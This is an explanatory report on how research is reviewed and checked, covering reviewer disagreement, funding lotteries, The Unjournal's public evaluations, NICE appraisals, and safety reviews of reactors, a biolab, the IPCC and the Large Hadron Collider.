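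The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so general harshness, the second part, accounted for only 9% of the total. Removing it takes little effort and makes the process fairer to anyone who draws a harsh reviewer, but it leaves the much larger differences of opinion about particular papers. Stable differences between reviewers were also a small part of the disagreement in the Norwegian data, at 3.1%. Hesselberg and colleagues expect little from training aimed at individual reviewers. They expect more from clearer criteria and more structured forms, but still only small gains.

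Asking reviewers to rank proposals instead of rating them may make reviews more reliable when the proposals are close. Ranking makes reviewers choose between proposals they would have rated the same. In the two-phase competition, ranking raised reliability from 0.54 to 0.59 in the first phase and from 0.25 to 0.38 in the second.

### Lotteries near the funding line

If reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals are best, a funder can stop asking them to rank those proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and that NIH then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. By 2016, New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

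A lottery over the whole top 20% would discard some useful information, because the very best scores did predict more citations. A funder would do better to fund the few outstanding proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. It could set the width of the middle group by having two panels score a sample of proposals and including those on which the panels often disagree.

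The draw would save reviewers from arguing over differences they can't detect and prevent favouritism within the middle group. It would also produce better evidence than either NIH analysis, because only chance would separate winners from losers. The funder could follow both groups and see how much difference its money made.

Lotteries work best when the proposals are interchangeable. If only one proposal in the middle group addresses an urgent safety question, the funder shouldn't leave that question to luck. It could set aside money for it first, and hold a draw only if several teams offer to study it. A lottery can help choose proposals, but it can't settle whether a safety claim is true once the research is finished.

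### When disagreement is worth having

After the 2021 decisions, NeurIPS showed the chairs who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written. Their replies covered 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of replies, the chair described the paper as borderline and said it could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair said the other committee was right. Disagreement over borderline papers is noise, and averaging more opinions or drawing lots is a reasonable response to it.

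In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that had made much the same contribution. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw, including one that the committee had chosen for special attention. Averaging is wrong in such cases, because one reviewer who has found a real error should outweigh any number who missed it.

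Funders and editors can't tell from the scores alone what kind of disagreement reviewers have. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, with the committee agreeing how to combine the scores. When reviewers disagree about rigour, someone can often check the disputed step. Further checking may not resolve a disagreement about significance, such as the one among reviewers of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical papers. In that case, seeing both opinions helps a reader more than seeing an average.

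In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule was sensible because it let in an unusual paper with only one committee's support but kept out papers with demonstrated errors. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions that the committees worked out together.

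## How is an evaluation commissioned from outside?

A funder can pay an outside expert to check a disputed calculation. Two organisations routinely commission such checks. The Unjournal, a US nonprofit founded in 2023, pays experts to evaluate research publicly, often before anyone has requested an evaluation. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sends each company's case for a new treatment to independent academics before deciding whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for it.

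### Paying experts to review in public

Despite its name, The Unjournal publishes evaluations, not papers. It mainly covers economics and other quantitative social science, and an evaluation goes through five steps:

1. Specialists search working papers and other freely available research for work that could affect important decisions.
2. An evaluation manager recruits experts, usually two.
3. Each expert writes a report, gives ratings with a range to show uncertainty, and says what tier of journal the work deserves.
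4. The authors may reply, and the experts may then adjust their reports.
5. The manager summarises the results, and The Unjournal publishes the whole package.

According to The Unjournal's *Bridging the Rigor/Impact Gaps for EA-relevant Research Questions*, each additional evaluation package costs about $1,700. The two evaluators get $450 each, the manager gets $400, and the rest pays for choosing the paper, editing and administration. At the target rate of about $50 an hour, $450 pays for nine hours of an expert's time. The full cost is higher because evaluation payments are only a fifth of the budget, and most of the rest goes to salaries. If the evaluators' $900 is a fifth of the full cost, a package costs about $4,500.

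The Unjournal supports public evaluation because, it argues, charities and funders make large decisions using research that no outsider has checked properly. Journals can take years and, in its view, reward cleverness and novelty over credibility. The most rigorous journals often won't consider work from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Comments on internet forums arrive quickly but can miss technical problems. Unlike a journal's decision to accept a paper, a public evaluation also lets a funder see why an expert doubted a particular number.

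The Unjournal's best example is its evaluation of a 2022 analysis that no journal had published. The analysis strongly influenced more than $145 million in clean-water grants by GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. The evaluators found the analysis useful but raised substantial problems with how it combined studies and estimated costs. The authors replied in detail and adopted many of the suggestions. GiveWell told The Unjournal that the exchange strengthened its confidence in water chlorination.

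That account comes from The Unjournal itself, and the evaluation supported a decision GiveWell had already made. But with $145 million at stake, a $1,700 evaluation pays for itself if it improves the use of the money by one part in 85,000. The Unjournal has also evaluated a survey that asked experts about best practices for AI companies. Both evaluators rated it highly but warned about biased sampling and the gap between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and carrying it out.

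Researchers can't always prevent an evaluation. The Unjournal asks junior researchers for permission, but it invites senior authors of influential work to take part without asking their permission. The Unjournal's *Unjournal evaluating 1+ research output per relevant ~EA-funded organization* describes a plan to evaluate research from every relevant organisation that had received more than about $300,000 from funders linked to effective altruism. Each organisation could nominate a piece of its own research. Otherwise, The Unjournal would choose one that seemed influential.

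An organisation might reasonably object to being evaluated from outside. The Unjournal concedes that academics may misunderstand the goals of applied research, and it allows exceptions where publication could spread dangerous information. It also says it evaluates the research, not the organisation, but readers who have seen only one evaluation may judge the organisation by it. Letting the organisation nominate the work is fairer to its staff but less informative for a funder, who would learn about the organisation's best work instead of its typical work.

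### Starting from a decision

A sound evaluation is of little use if nobody needed to know whether the paper was right. The Unjournal's second programme therefore starts with organisations that have decisions to make. The Unjournal's *Pivotal questions* describes the plan:

1. Ask organisations which uncertainties most affect their funding or policies.
2. Turn the best suggestions into precise questions, preferably with numerical answers.
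3. Record what the organisations and outside experts currently believe.
4. Choose roughly two to five relevant papers for each question and pay experts to evaluate them with that question in mind.
5. Ask the authors and the organisations to respond.
6. Publish a report that combines the evidence, and measure how beliefs have changed.

For example, a charity evaluator might ask how much a 16-week course of psychotherapy increases happiness, compared with giving people the same money in cash. Each question costs about $10,000 to $15,000, including the evaluations.

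The Unjournal drew up 19 candidate questions and chose four for a pilot. Animal Charity Evaluators suggested one, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggested two. The Unjournal's own team suggested the fourth, about the cost of growing meat from animal cells. This question has the fullest public record, but it is an imperfect test of the method because The Unjournal had no partner organisation for the question when it published its plan in July 2025.

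Funders ultimately wanted to know how much funding cultured meat would help animals, compared with other ways of spending the money. The answer depends on consumers, laws and population growth as well as cost. The Unjournal chose to focus on cost because engineers had published detailed studies that contradicted each other. One put the cost of cultured chicken at about $6 a pound. Another put the cost of cultured meat at $17 to $23 a pound and concluded that it was highly unlikely to become as cheap as ordinary meat.

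The first evaluation, in September 2025, covered a pessimistic forecast that the research group Rethink Priorities had published in 2022. The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that the evaluators found a units error, a small sample of forecasters and a presentation that hid how much the forecasters disagreed. Seinkmane (2025), the biologist among the evaluators, added that regulators had since approved at least eight products and that companies claimed costs below $20 a kilogram. The corrections were useful but came three years after the forecast. Three months after the evaluation, the company behind the $6 estimate closed, though The Unjournal points out that a company can fail for reasons unrelated to its technology.

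In May 2026, 24 people, including engineers, company staff and animal welfare researchers, attended an online workshop on what a kilogram of cultured chicken cells would cost to produce in 2036. The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026) lists eight public estimates, from $1 to $100, with a median of $22.50. Some people's ranges don't overlap. An analyst at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gave an 80% chance that the cost would fall between $18 and $40. The head of an Italian cultured meat company gave the same chance to a range of $80 to $200.

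Five of the eight also estimated the chance that spending $100,000 on cultured meat would help animals more than proven alternatives would.

| Respondent | Expected cost per kg | Chance that cultured meat is the better investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | $1 | 30% |
| Researcher at Tufts University | $10 | 85% |
| Anonymous industry participant | $20 | 15% |
| Researcher at the University of New South Wales | $50 | 40% |
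| Head of a cultured meat company | $100 | 92% |

In this group of five, the person who expected the meat to cost the most was the keenest on the investment, and the person who expected it to cost the least was fairly sceptical. If cost were the pivotal uncertainty, we would expect the opposite. Five people are too few to show a pattern, and one of them runs a company that would benefit from the money. But The Unjournal could easily have tested whether cost was pivotal at the start by asking funders if they would act differently if the cost turned out to be $10 instead of $50. If they wouldn't, a better cost estimate has little value to them.

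Making the question precise also made it less directly relevant to the funder's decision. The July 2025 version was about the cost of edible chicken meat, but by the workshop the question was about undifferentiated cells and assumed that companies had achieved large-scale production. This makes the answers easier to compare, but a funder still has to work out separately whether large-scale production will happen and whether anyone will want to eat the product.

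The project couldn't show whether beliefs had changed. The Unjournal's *CM Workshop · Beliefs Analysis* (2026) covers 15 submissions, two of them made after the workshop, but nobody had submitted both before and after. A further round was meant to fix this. Evaluations of the main cost studies were still to come when The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) appeared, ten months after the project began. The Unjournal had also dropped a planned forecasting tournament because it lacked money. But the workshop identified what experts disagreed about, such as whether companies could replace purified amino acids with cheaper ingredients, and that could help a funder choose what to research next.

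### How NICE checks a company's case

The NHS can't easily delay a decision about a new drug until researchers fully agree. Under NICE's standard process, the company submits its clinical evidence and an economic model of the drug's costs and benefits. One of nine academic groups, called external assessment groups (formerly evidence review groups), then critically reviews it. A separate committee issues a draft recommendation, consults on it and makes a final one.

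*Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* is an academic group's account of its work on one appraisal. The group's tasks were to check whether the company had followed NICE's methods, judge whether the company's analysis was appropriate, and look for other evidence or interpretations. The group could also put questions to the company and vary the assumptions in its confidential model to see how the results changed.

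The main result of such a model is a cost-effectiveness ratio:

cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost of the treatment ÷ extra quality-adjusted life years it provides

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health. If a drug costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.5 QALYs, the ratio is £24,000 per QALY. If the academic group thinks 0.3 QALYs is more realistic, the ratio rises to £40,000. During the period the main studies of the system cover, NICE generally looked for a ratio below £20,000 to £30,000, although it approved some treatments above that.

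*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) examined 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the academic group had recalculated the ratio at least once, with a median of seven recalculations. Of those 93 reports, 35% corrected a clear error, 18% corrected a departure from NICE's rules or good practice, and 89% tested a matter of judgement, such as how often patients would need heart monitoring.

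Errors are even more common when researchers count all those reported, including ones that didn't lead to a new ratio. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all 41 appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported errors, and 20 had five or more. Most were mistakes in copying data, in the model's logic or in arithmetic. Every model had been through at least one kind of validation, so a company's assurance that it has checked its own work should not count for much.

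Many of these errors hardly matter. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which correcting one changed the ratio by only £19. Radeva and colleagues found eight appraisals with errors important enough to appear in NICE's final document, and NICE recommended the treatment in all eight. The committee knew about the errors when it made those decisions, so the recommendations don't show that the errors were harmless.

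Changes to assumptions can have much larger effects. For rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, the company estimated a ratio of £18,883. The academic group made 21 recalculations and got ratios as high as £62,568, which the committee initially accepted as possible. That figure led the company to produce better evidence, and the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500, which it considered good value.

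The 2009–2014 appraisals suggest that the academic groups often influence decisions. Carroll and colleagues found that the groups' recalculations clearly influenced 55 of 76 draft recommendations and 44 of 93 final ones. Only 14 of 81 drafts were positive, but NICE eventually recommended 72 of the 100 treatments, at least for some patients. Companies offered a discount after the draft in 23 cases, and NICE then made a more favourable recommendation in 15 of them. So an evaluation can save the NHS money even when it doesn't lead to a rejection, because it gives companies a reason to lower their prices.

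These figures may overstate the effect. Carroll and colleagues counted a recalculation as influential whenever NICE's documents cited it in explaining a recommendation, but the committee might sometimes have reached the same decision without it. Some of the researchers also came from two groups that had done nearly a third of the appraisals, although neither group coded its own reports. Influence also does not show that the decisions improved. NICE could learn more by sending the same sample of submissions to two academic groups, as NeurIPS did with papers, and seeing whether they found the same errors and recommended similar assumptions.

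### Who controls each evaluation

Both systems keep the people under review from choosing or paying their reviewers, but they differ in what the reviewers can see and in what happens if nobody answers their criticism.

| | The Unjournal | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewers? | An evaluation manager | The appraisal system assigns one of nine academic groups |
| Who pays? | Mainly philanthropic grants | Public funds |
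| Who sets the scope? | The Unjournal, sometimes with an organisation that has a decision to make | NICE |
| What may reviewers see? | Public research and anything else the authors share | The company's evidence and confidential model, plus its answers to questions |
| Who controls publication? | The Unjournal | NICE, with some commercial figures removed |
| What if the authors don't answer? | The Unjournal can publish anyway | NICE can decline to recommend the treatment |

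The Unjournal is least independent in its funding. Its grants have come especially from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports organisations whose research The Unjournal wants to evaluate. It has also applied for money from Coefficient Giving while preparing to evaluate the $17-to-$23 cost study, which that funder commissioned under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Publishing the evaluations makes it harder for a funder to influence them unnoticed. It gives less protection against The Unjournal choosing not to evaluate something, because then nothing is published for outsiders to check.

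NICE's weakness is that outsiders can't check everything its reviewers saw. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*, a comparison of how three countries assess cancer drugs, found that NICE had removed the estimated health gains from its published documents 42% of the time. Without those figures, readers can't recalculate the cost-effectiveness ratio. But if NICE promised to publish everything, companies might share less with the reviewers. Confidentiality is easier to accept here because a public body sees the full evidence and makes the decision.

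Each NICE review must take much more than nine hours of an expert's time, since a typical one involves several recalculations and further work after the draft. NICE gets more for its money because it can make companies respond. In 60 of the 81 appraisals with a draft, the academic group did more work before the final decision, and in 58 of those the draft had been negative. A company that wants to sell to the NHS has a strong reason to answer, whereas a researcher who ignores The Unjournal loses little. When AI developers invite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review their risk reports, they are in a similar position to those researchers because they still decide how to respond.

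NICE also avoids a problem The Unjournal has had. Nobody has to wait for an Unjournal evaluation, so it can arrive after people have stopped needing it. The NHS normally waits for NICE's recommendation, so a slow review delays the decision and some patients wait longer for a useful drug.

### Six months to consider one essay

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord published *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an influential essay on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI models by rewarding successful answers. Using OpenAI's data, he compared the benefits of more reinforcement learning with those of letting a model use more computing power when it answers. The preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, estimates that a gain requiring 100 times as much computing power when the model answers typically requires 10,000 times as much in training.

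The two numbers come from comparing slopes. Suppose each step along a chart's horizontal axis multiplies computing power by ten. If performance rises half as fast with computing power used for training as with computing power used for answering, a gain that takes two steps in answering (10² = 100) takes four in training (10⁴ = 10,000). Ord concluded that such increases in training would soon be impractical, so most further gains from this approach would require much more computing for each answer.

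Ord's argument looked like a good case for a commissioned evaluation because it mattered to anyone predicting AI progress and depended on a short chain of calculations that an expert could check. Some charts lacked numbers on their axes, so Ord had to judge the slopes by eye. In February 2026 the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruism, held a week-long discussion of his essays, and Ord was due to reply daily, according to *Scaling series*. But by April nobody had independently checked the whole calculation, according to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026).

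The Unjournal was then asking its team and advisers whether it should still do so. It acknowledged that the time for a rapid response had passed. Researchers had since reported training methods that seemed to overcome earlier limits, and Ord was describing his prediction as "appreciable slowing in 2027+". A useful evaluation would now have to cover the newer work as well as check the original numbers.

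The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026) records that respondents disagreed. One thought it was too late and another doubted that it was a priority. Two were undecided, and one wanted to evaluate the essay alongside the newer papers before Ord's predictions came due. On 29 April, Ord said he would welcome a more formal analysis but wouldn't take part. By 7 June, The Unjournal thought the idea was worth revisiting but had recorded no decision.

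Ord also explained his position more precisely than he had in public. He attributed about 60% of the speed of earlier progress to growth in computing power and 40% to other causes. He expected computing power's contribution to fall by about half, from 60% to 30%, so progress would continue at about 70% of its previous speed unless something else made up the difference. This is a much weaker claim than the one some readers took from the essay, that reinforcement learning was close to its limit. The Unjournal learned this by writing to Ord, which it could have done in October with very little effort.

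The respondents suggested several ways to work faster. Three were willing to publish with only one evaluator if necessary, and one of them suggested inviting several and going ahead as soon as the first report arrived. Another proposed asking experts to spend only an hour on a paper's most important claim. Some favoured using AI tools, and The Unjournal has separately proposed comparing AI models' reviews with those by human experts.

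A single evaluator is a reasonable compromise for checking a calculation like Ord's, but not for judging how important or promising a paper is. Publishing the first report as provisional and adding others later would keep most of the speed of using one evaluator without presenting one person's opinion as settled.

The respondent who proposed one-hour reviews also suggested booking experts' time before The Unjournal had chosen a paper. Recruiting could then begin before the research appeared, much as NICE has its academic groups in place before a company submits its evidence. Reserving ten hours from each of ten experts would cost $5,000 at The Unjournal's usual rate, between a third and a half of the price of a Pivotal Questions project. Some of those hours would be wasted if nothing urgent came up or the available experts didn't know the subject.

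The Unjournal is unlikely to offer this service for alignment research soon. Most of the respondents who addressed the question opposed moving into technical AI safety, because other organisations already worked on it or because it lay outside The Unjournal's expertise. One respondent suggested reviewing AI companies' technical reports, which journals rarely cover, but he was also "very much opposed" to competing in technical AI safety more broadly.

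## How do other fields check research when an error could be catastrophic?

A mistake by NICE may eventually show up in patients' results, but reviewers of a nuclear safety study have to find its errors before an accident reveals them. Four such reviews are well documented. Reviewers found serious mistakes in a reactor study and in plans for an animal disease laboratory. Reviewers of a climate report missed one, and reviewers of a particle collider reported none.

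### The odds of a meltdown

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to change a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. The commission wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt and how much harm would follow. It couldn't learn this from experience, because even by 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total. If each had a 1% chance of melting down every year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time.

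The Reactor Safety Study calculated the odds of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to its possible causes. If a system fails only when two independent valves both stick, and each sticks once in 1,000 times, the system fails once in a million times. The method was new for reactors, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official who had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

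The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the earlier agency, published the study in October 1975. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

After a senior congressman complained about the study, the commission appointed seven people in 1977 to review it, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The commission chose a mix of past critics of the study, past defenders and people with no history on either side, though an agency that picks its own reviewers can easily pick friendly ones. Lewis reported that the commissioners never tried to influence the group, although one reviewer took a senior research job at the commission a month before the report came out.

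*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the Reactor Safety Study "inscrutable", even though the review group had heard testimony for a year and had the cooperation of the commission's staff. To check a calculation, a reader had to follow it from the main report through a series of appendices.

The Lewis Committee couldn't tell whether a study's estimate of the risk of a nuclear meltdown was too high or too low. The study had paid too little attention to single causes that disable several systems at once, which lowered the estimate. It had also ignored the ability of plant staff to improvise in an emergency, which raised it. But the committee was certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five either way. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*,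 from the electricity industry's research institute, disputes part of this, arguing that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had most likely overstated it.

The worst calculation concerned the control rods that shut a reactor down. Experience suggested that one rod fails to work about once in 10,000 times, and the study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together:

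1. If the rods fail independently, the chance is (1 in 10,000)³, or one in a trillion.
2. If all the rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the chance is one in a million.
3. The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Neither average is well justified, because nobody had shown that the true value lay midway between the two models' estimates on any scale. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

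Outsiders had already had a chance to catch such problems, because the study team had circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. But few organisations could afford to check a study that had cost millions of dollars, and much of the relevant expertise was in the reactor industry. The team also ignored or evaded some good criticism. One company reported that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version. When other critics worried about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's own figures and got ten times the limit.

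In response to the review, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent Congress a statement in January 1979 that withdrew the commission's endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff had to enclose the review with every copy of the study they sent out and find out which past decisions had relied on the study's numbers. Ten years later, the commission set up a formal committee to review the study's successor.

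Staff could still use the method to compare one kind of accident with another, and the study's ranking of the dangers proved more useful than its headline number. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not given these risks enough priority. Ten weeks after Hendrie's statement, a small leak through a stuck valve, made worse by operators' mistakes, melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

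### From 70% to 0.11%

The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to build a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which infects nearly every animal exposed to it. The United States had not had an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, according to *Biological Research* (2009), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO.

After the watchdog criticised the department's analysis, Congress ordered a new risk assessment of the site. It also told the National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, to review the assessment, so the department could not choose its own reviewers. Congress barred the department from committing construction money until the review was complete, but did not require the review to be favourable.

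The first review, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), rejected the department's conclusion that the risk was comparatively low. The reviewers pointed out that the department's own figures gave a nearly 70% chance that an escaped virus would cause infection outside the laboratory during the laboratory's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. They thought even that risk was underestimated, because the assessment had left out the daily cleaning of rooms that held large animals, as well as the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium.

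Congress ordered a second assessment and a second review. This time the department combined 142 possible events and estimated a 0.11% chance of an accidental release over 50 years. The estimated annual chance had fallen from about one in 42 to one in 46,000.

Some of this fall may have been real, because the department now had more detailed designs for the building. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) rejected much of the reasoning. The department had assumed, with little justification, that its staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. It had also treated failures as independent when one could make another more likely, and described optimistic figures as conservative.

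Small biases multiply in this kind of calculation. Suppose a release requires four independent failures, each with a true chance of one in 10, so the chance of a release is one in 10,000. An analyst who puts each failure at one in 100 gets one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times too low, although each input is only 10 times too low. The error is larger still if one failure makes another more likely. For example, if the second failure always follows the first, the true chance of a release is one in 1,000.

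The department had also made mistakes that exaggerated the risk. It used a measure of earthquake shaking that may have overstated the hazard by a factor of about 20 for such a low building. It also assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the available virus. As a result, the assessment estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to cause a release, whereas the 2010 reviewers had thought human error was the most likely cause. Unlike the Reactor Safety Study, which at least gave regulators a useful ranking of the dangers, this assessment could have led the department to spend money on stronger walls that should have gone to training.

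The reviewers saw the building plans, which were 65% complete, and thought they looked sound. They couldn't verify many of the results because the department had presented its data and methods poorly. They said the flaws in the risk assessment didn't mean the laboratory itself was flawed. But they gave no estimate of their own, so Congress knew that the department's figure of 0.11% was probably too low without knowing by how much. The reviews forced the department to redo its analysis and held up construction money, but the government eventually built the laboratory and held an opening ceremony in 2023.

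### A wrong date in a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, asks scientists to assess what other researchers have published. It reviews their drafts in stages:

1. Outside experts comment on the first draft.
2. Experts and governments comment on a revised draft and on a draft summary for policymakers.
3. Governments comment on the final version of the summary, then approve it line by line at a meeting with the authors.

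Review editors are supposed to check that the authors have dealt with the comments. For the assessment published in 2007, reviewers submitted about 90,000.

One chapter nevertheless said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers that large can't melt so fast. The authors had cited a report by the conservation charity WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept the date. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

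The chapter needed one person responsible for tracing an alarming claim back to its source, with the authority to hold up the chapter until the authors had answered. More reviewers would probably not have helped. Governments' line-by-line approval offered no protection because it covered only the summary, which didn't include the date.

The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures but not to reassess the climate science. In August 2010 the council recommended that review editors identify the most significant criticisms and that authors answer those in detail. It also called for clearer rules on using sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and advised authors to give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. The council also proposed an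 executive committee and a conflict-of-interest policy, and the IPCC adopted both in 2011.

These reforms are sensible, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. The IPCC could also pick a few hundred claims at random from each draft and pay people to check them against their sources. That would catch some errors that no reviewer had thought to question and provide an estimate of how many remained.

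### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched. Physics World reported that two critics filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the machine.

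CERN's management commissioned a safety study in 2003 and an update before the launch of the Large Hadron Collider. The president of CERN's governing council then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. According to CERN, the committee consists of 20 outside scientists who advise the council. Five of them, including a Nobel laureate, examined the update in detail. They also had a longer technical paper on black holes. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano was an author of both the update and the paper, so the two were not independent analyses.

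The main argument for safety comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth at even higher energies. According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the Earth has already been through about 100,000 times as many such collisions as the collider would ever produce. But this argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision between two beams might be slow enough to stay. The paper on black holes closed the gap in three steps:

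1. Black holes this small should evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived.
3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The committee endorsed the conclusions unanimously, and CERN started the collider without changing anything. The panel's report is four pages long, gives no probability of disaster and describes no calculations of its own. The panel's members were physicists and the right people to check the physics, but a reader also needs to know how often an argument that convinces five such experts turns out to be wrong.

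### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very low risk estimate shouldn't be taken at face value. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually far higher than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

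P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. A flawed argument doesn't make catastrophe likely, since its conclusion may still be true. For example, the claimed risk might be one in a billion, with a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if it is.

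1. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
2. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in ten million.
3. The total is about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the claimed risk.

About 99% of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. No argument, even a checked one, is reliable enough to support a number that small.

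When the claimed risk is close to zero, uncertainty about the argument behind it can raise the estimate far more than lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. This correction matters only for very small risks. If a study puts the chance of an accident at 10%, adding one in ten million makes no practical difference.

To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In another study they cite, roughly 11% of the statistical results sampled from two leading journals contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Most such errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so 11% would be far too high an estimate of how often a safety argument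 fails.

An earlier American collider is a closer comparison. An influential analysis estimated the risk that it would make a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

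Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. Ord and colleagues use the episode to show that experts can miss an important flaw. It also shows that a flawed argument can reach the right conclusion. That is a reason to assign a low value to P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, but we can't determine how low from one case.

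### What if the inputs are guesses?

One objection is that the calculation replaces an expert's careful number with two made-up ones. Ord and colleagues concede much of this, writing that we have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A) for the collider. The table shows how much the total depends on the two guesses when the claimed risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1 million |
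|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 910 million |

The highest total is about 9,000 times the lowest, and the difference could change a decision. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. The world had about 6.5 billion people at the time, so a one in ten million chance of destroying it amounts to 650 expected deaths, which is within that limit. If both guesses are one in 1,000, as in their illustration of the formula, the total is one in a million, or 6,500 expected deaths, which is well over the limit.

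Lewis and colleagues faced a similar problem with the Reactor Safety Study, whose authors had to judge how likely their models were to be right. Lewis's group defended such judgements when the people making them had long experience of the system, citing racecourse odds, which match race results remarkably well over time. They recommended extra caution where nobody had any experience.

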